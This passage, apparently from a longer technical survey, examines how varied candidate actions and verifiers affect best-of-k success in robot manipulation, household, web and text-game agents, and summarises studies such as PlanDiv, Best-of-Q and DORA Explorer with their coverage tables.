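A robot simulator can reliably return to an earlier state, unlike a coding agent's container. *PlanDiv* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator to measure coverage by executing every candidate. Eight candidates that followed different plans included a successful one more often than eight that followed the same plan.

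### Executing every candidate

The generator was a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. Each candidate was a chunk of eight short movements. The tasks came from CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm must carry out five instructions in a row.

From 200 such chains, the researchers collected the states in which the arm starts on a new instruction. For each candidate in a given state, they reset the simulator to that state, executed the candidate's eight movements, and let a fixed policy continue until the arm completed the instruction or 360 steps had passed. They counted a candidate as useful if the arm completed the instruction.

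| How the candidates were drawn | Coverage, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All under one plan | 76.2% | 80.2% | 83.2% | 86.1% |
| Each under a different plan | 76.2% | 83.4% | 88.8% | 92.1% |

The first candidate failed in 23.8% of the states. With eight candidates under one plan, coverage rose by 9.9 points, so perfect selection could correct 9.9/23.8, or 41.6%, of the first candidate's failures. With eight different plans, it could correct 66.8%.

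A real verifier might not reach either figure. Oracle selection counts lucky successes, and a tiny difference in a grasp may decide whether a block slips. When the researchers kept the plan fixed and changed only the random numbers used to produce the motion, the outcome changed in 7.2% of states. To match oracle selection, a verifier would have to predict such changes before the arm moves.

### What doubling the candidates adds

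Suppose that every candidate in some state follows the same approach and succeeds with probability q. Coverage with k candidates is 1 − (1 − q)^k, so doubling their number adds

(1 − q)^k − (1 − q)^(2k) = (1 − q)^k · [1 − (1 − q)^k].

The first factor is the probability that the original k candidates all fail. The factor in brackets is the probability that at least one of the k new candidates succeeds.

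When q = 0.3, going from four candidates to eight adds 18 percentage points of coverage, but going from eight to 16 adds only 5. When q = 0, adding candidates doesn't help, and the state counts toward the blind-spot floor that also limits coding agents.

The gain from each doubling doesn't always shrink from the start, though. A doubling adds most when the original k candidates have a 50% chance of including a success. If q is only 0.05, going from four to eight candidates adds 15 percentage points and going from eight to 16 adds 22.

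If the candidates follow different approaches with success probabilities q₁ to q_k, coverage is instead

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)···(1 − q_k).

One approach that works is enough to make this positive. But spreading the candidates across approaches lowers the chance of success in states where the usual approach already worked. Suppose approach A succeeds 30% of the time in half of the states and never in the others, and approach B does the reverse. If all eight candidates follow A, at least one succeeds 94% of the time in the first half and none ever succeeds in the second, for an average of 47%. With four candidates of each kind, at least one succeeds 76% of the time in every state.

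A single value of q doesn't fit the CALVIN results. If every candidate had a 76.2% chance of success in every state, four candidates would cover 99.7% of states instead of the observed 83.2%, so the states must differ a lot in difficulty, as coding tasks do. Under one plan, the last two doublings of the number of candidates added 3.0 and 2.9 points, so using more than eight would probably raise coverage above 86%.

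### Drawing candidates under different latent plans

A plan in PlanDiv is a latent vector, a list of numbers whose meaning the model works out during training. At each decision, the policy does the following:

1. The main network processes the images and the instruction once.
2. A small planner turns a set of learned starting vectors into up to eight plans and gives each a prior probability.
3. A decoder writes one chunk of movements for each plan. It starts with every position blank and fills in the ones it is most confident about, over four rounds.
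4. The policy executes the chunk whose tokens have the highest average log-probability.

The generator's own probabilities serve as the verifier, so the method needs no second model.

The training data are demonstrations that nobody has labelled with plans. The training program hides part of a demonstrated chunk and measures how well the decoder restores it under each plan. Plan k then receives a share of the credit proportional to

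(α_k · p_k)^(1/τ),

where α_k is the plan's prior probability, p_k is the probability the decoder gives to the hidden tokens under that plan, and τ is 0.5. A plan that makes the hidden tokens twice as likely therefore gets four times the credit. This lets plans specialise in different kinds of demonstration. A separate penalty keeps their vectors from becoming too similar.

The penalty and the way credit was divided among plans both mattered. With both parts of the training in place, going from one candidate to four raised the average number of completed instructions per chain by 0.28. The gain was 0.20 without the penalty. It was 0.18, about the same as with ordinary resampling, both when all plans got equal credit and when nearly all the credit went to the best one. Equal credit led the policy to use its plans most evenly, so even use of the plans wasn't enough to produce the larger gain.

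To test whether the plans caused the differences between candidates, the researchers also held all the random numbers fixed and changed only the plan. The outcome changed in 16.2% of states, more than twice as often as when they changed only the random numbers.

### From coverage to completed tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared sampling from different plans with three kinds of resampling. The first used the same trained model but drew every sample from its most probable plan. The second used a similar decoder trained without plans, and the third used an ordinary decoder that generates one token at a time. The table gives success rates for completing all five instructions of a CALVIN chain and for LIBERO-Long, a benchmark of ten long manipulation tasks.

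| Source of candidates | CALVIN, k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | LIBERO-Long, k = 1 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token decoder | 54.8% | 61.9% | 63.9% | 84.8% | 87.6% |
| Decoder without plans | 56.1% | 62.9% | 64.9% | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| One plan | 56.9% | 62.1% | 64.4% | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| Different plans | 56.9% | 65.1% | 69.9% | 86.4% | 91.8% |

On CALVIN, eight candidates sampled from different plans beat eight from a single plan by 5.5 points over 1,000 chains, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. The leads with four candidates are less certain. On LIBERO-Long, for example, the difference is 13 episodes out of 500.

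Executing the candidates also allows coverage to be measured separately from selection. With four candidates under one plan, coverage was 83.2% of states and the chosen candidate succeeded in 77.8%. With different plans, coverage was 88.8% and the chosen candidate succeeded in 83.2%. The verifier missed a useful candidate in about 5.5% of states in both cases, so success rose by almost as much as coverage.

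This is good evidence that the candidates were limiting performance, since only they changed and the scoring rule did not. But a perfect verifier would also have reached 83.2% with the four candidates from one plan, so in this setting perfect selection would have helped as much as better candidates did.

The additional plans helped only because the policy could choose among them. A random pick from four different plans succeeded in 74.8% of states, slightly less than the first candidate's 76.2%. Choosing with a score that also used the plan's prior and a learned value estimate succeeded in 84.8%.

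On a real robot arm, the method had its largest advantage on tasks with more than one solution. It succeeded in 51 of 54 trials of putting two blocks in a tray or moving a can around an obstacle, compared with 40 for a policy that outputs a single motion. On a pushing task with one solution, the method scored 25 out of 25 and the single-motion policy scored 24. The two policies also had different decoders, so the plans may not account for the whole difference.

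### Motions that differ without changing the outcome

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, also executed every candidate, with 16 from each of 48 recorded states in four simulated kitchen tasks. Their generator, Cosmos Policy, outputs each motion with a predicted image of its result. A random pick succeeded 68.9% of the time, and oracle selection would have reached 79.2%.

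The whole difference came from six of the 48 states, in which some candidates succeeded and others failed. Selection could not change the outcome in the other 42, because every candidate succeeded in 32 of them and every candidate failed in ten. In the six mixed states, 17.7% of the candidates succeeded on average, so oracle selection gains 6 × (1 − 0.177)/48, or 10.3 percentage points.

The researchers scored the candidates in three ways: by the model's own value estimate, by the similarity between the current and predicted images, and by a vision-language model's judgement of progress. The image comparison chose a useful candidate in one of the six mixed states and the other two methods chose none, while random picks would succeed in about one. Ten of the failures were therefore due to missing candidates, and five or six to poor selection, depending on the scoring method. The six mixed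 states came from only three runs of the robot, so the proportions could easily differ elsewhere.

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether more varied motions would help. From 32 saved candidates per state, they picked sets of four or eight with motions far apart. Coverage was 72.9% with four and 77.1% with eight, the same as for the first four or eight candidates drawn. Two motions can differ widely in their numbers and both miss the handle. The plans in PlanDiv also moved candidates further apart, but their training tied them to differences between successful demonstrations, which may be why the plans raised coverage.

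### A household agent with mostly good candidates

In another experiment, a small agent's candidates were usually adequate and the verifier was the problem. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent with 3 billion parameters that does household tasks in a simulator. The agent chooses named actions such as `navigate(table)` or `pick(apple)`, and the simulator carries out the movements. The method, VeGAS, samples 16 actions at each step, each with its own reasoning. A verifier of the same size gives five yes-or-no verdicts on each action, and the agent executes the action with the most yes verdicts.

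They measured coverage on LangR, a benchmark that tests agents on unfamiliar wordings and new kinds of task.

| Number of candidates | At least one correct action |
|---|---|
| 2 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 79.4% |
| 10 | 89.4% |

These results are weaker evidence than the CALVIN figures because OpenAI's o3 model judged which actions were correct, and not all of the actions were executed. As on CALVIN, coverage rose more slowly than it would have if every step had been equally hard.

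The agent completed 65% of the tasks without a verifier, 64% with an untrained verifier built on the same base model as the agent, and 71% with a trained verifier. On a second benchmark, EB-ALFRED, the corresponding figures were 44%, 44% and 49%.

Training a verifier requires examples of mistakes, but the demonstrations contained only successes. Singhi and colleagues had o3 write a failed version of each successful run, with errors such as fetching the wrong object or trying to pick something up before finding it. They also had o3 explain why each action was right or wrong, and trained the verifier on these explanations.

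According to the project page for *Think Twice, Act Once*, majority voting stayed near 65% on LangR as the number of candidates grew, while the trained verifier rose to about 72% with the same number of model calls.

The high average coverage may hide gaps on particular tasks. The agent had not practised instructions to move every object of a certain kind, and its success on them rose only from 25% to 34%. Singhi and colleagues don't report coverage for each kind of task, so the remaining failures could come from either the agent or the verifier.

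Training also mattered more than size in verifying robot motions. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* trained a very small verifier on 100 of the policy's own runs per task. When this verifier chose between two motions, average success rose from 78.8% to 82.3%, while a random choice gave 77.5%. GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra did no better with the same kind of choice, although they received less detailed information about the robot's earlier movements.

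### Policies that nearly always propose the same motion

Attarian, Vyse and colleagues (2026), in *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers*, found that best-of-k can effectively become best-of-one with diffusion policies, which generate motions by refining random noise. A policy trained on a single task can produce nearly the same motion every time, even when it starts from different noise.

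The researchers therefore stopped training early, which made the policy somewhat weaker but its candidates more varied. With ten candidates and a verifier trained on the policy's own successes and failures, success rates on four simulated tasks rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. On the task of fitting a square part onto a peg using camera images, the rate rose from 70.1% to 83.5%. They did not compare these results with a fully trained policy that draws one candidate, so it isn't clear whether stopping early helped overall.

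A simple navigation task shows why the variety was useful. The demonstrations went through a wide gap and a narrow gap equally often. The policy learned both routes but often hit the wall at the narrow gap, and succeeded in 59% of runs. A verifier choosing among 30 candidates steered it mostly towards the wide gap, and success rose to 90%.

Policies can lose such alternatives even when the task has them. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) sampled motions from policies that, like diffusion policies, turn noise into actions. In one state, the robot could push a T-shaped block equally well from the left or the right, but every sample went to the same side. Replacing a sampled motion with the average of 64 samples lowered success on this task only from 97% to 95%. If the samples had been split between left and right, their average would have fallen between them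 and probably failed.

Models that handle many tasks can also learn a narrow range of actions. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* that fine-tuned models often memorise the demonstrated motions, so repeated samples converge. Their method succeeded 48.1% of the time with four candidates and 48.4% with 64, in results that Zhang and colleagues cite. As with language models trained on board games, imitating the examples more closely left fewer alternatives.

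Attarian and colleagues did not see this problem when they tested a multitask model on 11 tasks outside its fine-tuning data. Choosing among ten motions raised its average success from 25.5% to 56.3%. Guidance, which uses the same kind of verifier to adjust a motion while the policy is still forming it, reached 75.3%, so the verifier could improve motions well beyond the best it found among ten samples. On the camera-based versions of the single-task experiments, however, guidance did no better on one task, and only slightly better on the other, than choosing among ten motions with the value-based verifier.

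### What carries over to text commands

The same coverage calculation applies to motions and commands. Eight commands based on one wrong diagnosis are like eight motions that all approach an obstacle from the blocked side. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) found in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* that dividing samples among approaches also helps language models. They trained models on Countdown number puzzles using worked solutions from two search methods. One method follows a single line of calculation to its end, and the other explores many lines side by side. After ordinary training, a model tended to use the same method every time it tried a given puzzle, even when the training data contained equal numbers of solutions from each method.

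The researchers then trained a separate model on each method and gave each model half of the draws. With 1,024 draws in total, coverage rose by up to 8 points on ordinary puzzles and up to 20 points on puzzles that suited only one of the methods. Success with a single draw was about the same or slightly lower. Each draw was a complete solution, so the experiment doesn't show whether the approach works for single commands.

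Another option is to vary the instruction. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a robot policy several rewordings of the same instruction. The best motion was closer to a human demonstration than the best from repeated sampling or from adding random noise, and combining rewordings with repeated sampling worked better still. However, closeness to a demonstration is only a rough guide to success. A text agent's harness could easily reword a task too, but a careless rewording could change the task.

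Other parts of the robot methods depend on motions being continuous. Guidance can nudge a motion in a better direction, but there is no halfway point between two shell commands. Counting exact duplicates is useful for commands but of little use for motions, because two motions nearly always differ slightly. PlanDiv's latent plans also come from many demonstrations of short, fixed-length chunks. None of these studies tested whether plans like these could separate different diagnoses of a software fault.

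Text agents can spend more time on selection than robots can. A robot that makes 30 movements a second and executes eight per chunk needs a new chunk every 267 milliseconds. PlanDiv usually met that limit with four candidates, but with eight it took a median of 288 milliseconds. A terminal agent can usually wait while a verifier compares its candidate commands in pairs.

Verifiers of named actions may also transfer more easily between generators than verifiers of motions. The 3-billion-parameter verifier from VeGAS raised the success rate of a 72-billion-parameter model from 30% to 38% on EB-ALFRED, although it had not trained on that model's actions. Attarian and colleagues found no clear improvement when they used a verifier trained on one robot policy's runs to choose motions for another. If the instruction is to fetch a ball, `pick(sponge)` is wrong whichever model proposes it, whereas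 judging a grasp may depend on how a particular policy tends to fail.

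## Web and text-game agents asked for different actions

Zhang and colleagues had to train their robot policy to follow different plans, but a language-model agent can be prompted for different actions without such training. Two studies from 2026, one on websites and one in text games, each used a single prompt to get a list of candidate actions. The lists included useful actions that the models would not otherwise have taken, but also many poor ones, so the agents improved only when they had a good way to choose.

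### Three actions from one prompt

*Best-of-Q* used 590 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark that runs on 15 live websites. The generator is a vision-language model, which reads screenshots as well as text. At each step, the model must propose three candidate actions, each with its own reasoning. The prompt lists eight types of action, such as clicking, typing, scrolling and going back, and has instructions to use different types wherever several make sense. If only one type makes sense, the model may repeat it but must give each action a different purpose.

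The verifier is a learned value function, which estimates how likely each action is to lead to success. A 3-billion-parameter model converts the screenshot, the task and the action into numbers, and a network with about 11 million parameters turns those into a score. Only the smaller network needs training, and it learned from about 300,000 steps of successful and failed runs.

| Generator | One action per step | Random pick from the list | Value function picks |
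|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 40.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.1% | 58.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4% | 72.1% | 88.8% |

The smallest model gained the most, at 16.9 points, but it had also failed the most often without selection. Selection removed 28% of its failures, compared with 24% for the 72-billion-parameter model and 36% for GPT-4.1.

A random pick among independent draws performs the same as a single draw. When the models were asked for different actions, a random pick did 10 or 11 points worse than a single draw for the two stronger models, so the request lowered the average quality of their candidates. The drop may be somewhat exaggerated, because the appendix describes random exploration as a choice among the candidates other than the first, which is usually the model's top choice.

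The study doesn't compare this method with drawing three actions independently, so it doesn't show how much the request for variety contributed. The nearest comparison is with complete attempts. The success rate with the value function was about the same as the share of tasks the ordinary agent solved in at least one of two attempts.

### The same lists with different verifiers

The researchers also let language models choose from the lists. The results cover some of the generator and verifier pairings that were missing for the TMAX terminal agents.

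| Generator | One action | 7B model picks | 72B model picks | GPT-4.1 picks | Value function picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 44.6% | 52.2% | 54.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.1% | 68.2% | 73.5% | 73.6% | 76.6% |

When GPT-4.1 chose the actions, the smaller generator gained 15.5 points and the larger one gained 4.5. The smaller model's lists must therefore have contained many useful actions that it would not have chosen itself. But GPT-4.1 solved 82.4% of the tasks when it wrote its own actions and only 54.3% when it had to choose from the smaller model's. The 54.3% is also well below the 69.1% that the 72-billion-parameter model reached with one action per step. This is stronger evidence of a candidate limit than the TMAX experiments, although three candidates per step is a small number.

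The success rate also depended on which model's runs were used to train the verifier, a value function. With the smaller generator's lists, it was 55.7% when the runs came from that generator itself, 45.6% when they came from the 72-billion-parameter model, and 43.1% when they came from GPT-4.1.

*Best-of-Q* measured coverage on only one task, a flight search that the smaller agent always failed and GPT-4.1 always completed. A language model checked whether each list contained the action that GPT-4.1 had taken. The action was missing at 50.3% of steps. At 36.2% it was on the list but the value function chose another action, and at 13.6% the value function chose it.

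The researchers conclude that the generator's proposals are the main bottleneck. However, when the reference action was among the three candidates, the value function chose it only 27% of the time, less than the 33% expected from a random pick. GPT-4.1's run also took four steps, while the failed run shown in the paper took 30. Once the smaller agent had gone off course, the reference action may no longer have been the right one.

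### How a list differs from independent draws

The narrow agent in the earlier example proposes three actions with probabilities 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. Three independent draws include the second action only 27% of the time, while a list of three different actions always includes it. But the list also always includes the third action, so an agent picking from it at random would take that action on a third of steps instead of a twentieth. If the most probable action is usually right, a list therefore improves coverage but makes the average candidate worse.

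The items on a list also depend on one another, whereas independent draws share only the prompt and the history. The model generates each item with the earlier ones in context, so it can avoid repeating them, but a misreading of the page early in the reply can affect every later item.

Asking a model for a list may also bring out options that it knows about but rarely samples. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models can describe a distribution when asked but fail to reproduce it over separate calls. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2024), Xu, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 play 100 separate games of rock-paper-scissors. It reasoned in every game that it should choose at random, but across the games it clearly favoured rock.

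*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared sampling responses independently with asking for a list of them and with generating them one at a time while the model could see the earlier ones. Listing and one-at-a-time generation gave more varied responses of similar quality. The paper measured variety in wording and in the flow of the computation, so its results don't show whether the more varied sets were more likely to contain a correct response.

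Xu and colleagues used both alternatives in Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden opponents. Their agent listed its options for votes and secret moves in one reply, and wrote its options for public statements one at a time. When a language model chose among the options, the agent won 23% of games as a villager and 61% as a werewolf, compared with 22% and 61% for an agent that wrote only one option. When a policy trained by reinforcement learning made the choice instead, the agent won 30% and 70%, so varied options helped only once the agent had a better way to choose among them.

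### Twenty candidate actions in text games

*DORA Explorer* uses longer lists and needs no trained verifier. At each step, the model first decides whether to explore. If it is confident, it takes its most likely action. If it is stuck or unsure, the agent does the following:

1. It asks the model for 20 short commands in one reply.
2. It discards commands it has already used in response to the same observation.
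3. It scores each remaining command a by Score(a) = 0.8·μ(a) − 0.2·σ²(a). Here μ is the average log-probability of the command's tokens and σ² is the variance, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the list.
4. It picks a command at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ·Score(a)).

The variance term penalises commands that contain a few very unlikely tokens, which are often malformed. The model also sets λ, which controls how much the agent explores. If three commands score 0.8, 0.4 and 0, a λ of 2.5 gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. A λ of 10 gives the first one 98%, and a λ of 0 makes all three equally likely. The generator's own probabilities serve as the verifier, as with the robot policy that used latent plans.

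The researchers first tested a version with a fixed schedule for λ on a bandit problem, a button-choosing task like the one Schmied and colleagues used. One of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. Over 500 presses at temperature 0, Llama-3.1 8B chose the best button 10% of the time. With the new method it did so 70.3% of the time, compared with 74.3% and 82.4% for two standard bandit algorithms. But gradually lowering the temperature from 2 to 0 gave 69.8%, practically the same over 20 runs. With only five buttons, finding candidates is easy, so this task mostly tests how the agent chooses among them.

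Text games are a better test of the candidates because the player has to come up with the commands. The table shows the average share of available points in two groups of games, TextWorld (cooking tasks) and ScienceWorld (simple experiments).

| Model | TextWorld, ordinary prompt | TextWorld, ranked list | ScienceWorld, ordinary prompt | ScienceWorld, ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 29.2% | 45.4% | 13.5% | 19.0% |
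| Llama-3.1 8B | 40.7% | 50.2% | 15.5% | 16.9% |
| Mistral Small 22B | 62.3% | 74.3% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 64.0% | 71.1% | 54.4% | 63.4% |

All four models improved, and the gains did not consistently shrink or grow with model size. On Jericho, a set of long games written for human players, every model scored below 6% with either method.

Scoring the commands was essential. When the Qwen model picked commands at random from lists generated in the same way, it scored 15.3% in TextWorld, about half its score with the ordinary prompt. The study did not test 20 independent draws with the same scoring rule, so it can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of having more candidates either.

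### Fewer loops, but few extra successes in household tasks

*DORA Explorer* counts a loop whenever the agent repeats an action in response to the same observation. An agent recovers if it reaches a new state within the next three steps. These are the results for Llama-3.1 8B:

| Environment | Loops, ordinary prompt | Loops, ranked list | Recovery, ordinary prompt | Recovery, ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
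| TextWorld | 612 | 185 | 0.5% | 19.5% |
| ScienceWorld | 2,551 | 1,234 | 0.35% | 3.6% |
| ALFWorld | 811 | 111 | 0% | 10.8% |

Part of the reduction in loops comes from the agent's design, because it discards repeated commands whenever it explores. Telling the model to try something different when stuck did not reduce loops in TextWorld, where runs with that instruction had 663 loops.

In the household tasks of ALFWorld, the agent visited an average of 27.9 different states per task, up from 2.7, according to the project page for *DORA Explorer*. Its success rate rose only from 0% to 2.8%, or one success in 36 runs. Loops and visited states measure how varied an agent's behaviour is, and here the extra variety almost never led to success. In TextWorld, a similar reduction in loops came with a gain of more than nine points.

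### Candidates written after feedback

An agent can also judge each candidate before it writes the next. Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Review, Refine, Repeat*, call their version Iterative Agent Decoding. A verifier scores each candidate, and the next prompt includes the best and worst so far, with an instruction to improve on the best and avoid the mistakes of the worst. This feedback changes what the model is likely to write, so it can produce candidates that it would almost never produce by sampling repeatedly from the original prompt. However, the model can't write the candidates in parallel.

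On WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent succeeds if it finds a product that meets every requirement. With three rounds of feedback, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 40.3% to 44.7%, and Gemini-1.5-Pro's from 29.3% to 38.3%. Best-of-three sampling reached 41.1% and 30.3%. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute its smaller gains to low diversity among the three samples, and report that higher temperatures mainly added irrelevant product attributes. But best-of-three selected by agreement among the candidates, while the iterative method used a language model as a judge, so the judge could explain part of the difference.

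The other experiment is a fairer comparison. Gemini-1.5-Flash turned rough sketches into web pages, and both methods used the same verifier, which compared the layout with a reference page. With two candidates, the average layout score was 21.5 for independent draws and 24.8 with feedback. With six, the scores were 25.8 and 26.8. The experiment used the same layout score to select and evaluate candidates, so this was in effect oracle selection, and the figures measure the best candidate available. Feedback produced better candidates early on, but additional independent draws made up most of the difference.

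At a temperature of 0.1, where independent draws are nearly identical, best-of-k stopped improving at about 21.9, while the feedback method reached about 26. Feedback can therefore produce useful new candidates even when random sampling produces almost none. But an agent would rarely have a reference page to provide such accurate feedback.

Too much feedback can also make the candidates less diverse. Chakraborty and colleagues found this when they showed the model entire earlier pages, so they included only the first 200 to 300 tokens of each. This fits Gumaan's finding that small models tend to copy a failed call from their history.

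### When the verifier narrows the candidates

A verifier that guides generation can remove variety as well as add it. In beam search, for example, a model keeps several partial solutions, writes possible next steps for each, and continues only the ones the verifier scores highest. The remaining candidates can soon all be continuations of the same partial solution.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, measured this on mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator and a 7-billion-parameter verifier. They compared beam search with their own method, which builds each solution separately and accepts a proposed step with a probability that depends on its score, so it sometimes keeps lower-scoring steps. Diversity in this table is 1 minus the average overlap in wording between pairs of solutions, and coverage is pass@k. They used 100 problems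 from each benchmark.

| Method | MATH coverage | MATH diversity | OlympiadBench coverage | OlympiadBench diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent solutions | 80% | 0.487 | 46% | 0.551 |
| Beam search, scored by step correctness | 78% | 0.147 | 43% | 0.177 |
| Beam search, scored by predicted success | 82% | 0.140 | 46% | 0.168 |
| Random acceptance, best setting | 85% | 0.284 | 52% | 0.436 |

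Beam search removed about 70% of the diversity in wording, but coverage changed by at most three problems in 100. The random-acceptance method had the highest coverage, even though it produced less diversity than independent sampling. Most of the lost variety was evidently in wording or among wrong solutions, so diversity in wording is a poor guide to useful coverage.

Narrowing did more damage when the verifier was outside its training domain. On science questions, beam search guided by step-correctness scores was right 44.8% of the time, compared with 56.0% for a single unguided answer. A flaw in the verifier can push every solution in the same direction. In one problem about a number sequence, beam search kept calculating more terms. Each step was correct and scored almost 1, but none brought the solution closer to the answer.

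Selecting an action at each step also affects what an agent generates next, because each chosen action enters the history. Coverage rose when Zainullina and colleagues selected at each step, so this effect need not reduce coverage.

### States with few sensible actions

Asking for more variety can help only if the situation offers more than one reasonable action. The results for individual websites in *Best-of-Q* suggest that many steps in booking a flight offer only one. On Google Flights, picking at random from the list lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's success rate from 71.6% to 24.7%, and GPT-4.1's from 84.6% to 51.7%. On Wolfram Alpha, a site that answers typed questions, the 72-billion-parameter model's rate fell only from 79.7% to 72.5%, and GPT-4.1's rose slightly.

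Longer lists of candidate actions did not help the 7-billion-parameter web agent. Its success rate was 55.7% with three candidates, 53.9% with five and 54.5% with eight, and successful runs grew from 9.7 to 13.4 steps. The researchers found that long lists often contained filler, such as refreshing the page or restarting. They suggest that the value function did poorly because it was trained on lists of three, but one trained on lists of five did no better with eight candidates.

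An agent can avoid some of this harm by asking for alternatives only when it needs them. *DORA Explorer* compared letting the model decide when to explore with a fixed schedule that had the most exploration at the start of each game. In TextWorld, the fixed schedule scored 5.8% with the Qwen model, 21.0% with Llama-3.1 8B and 9.2% with Mistral, all far below their scores with the ordinary prompt. When the models decided when to explore, they scored 43.0%, 41.9% and 69.6%. The researchers ran this comparison only once, but the differences are large. Llama-3.1 8B chose to explore at just 4% of its steps.
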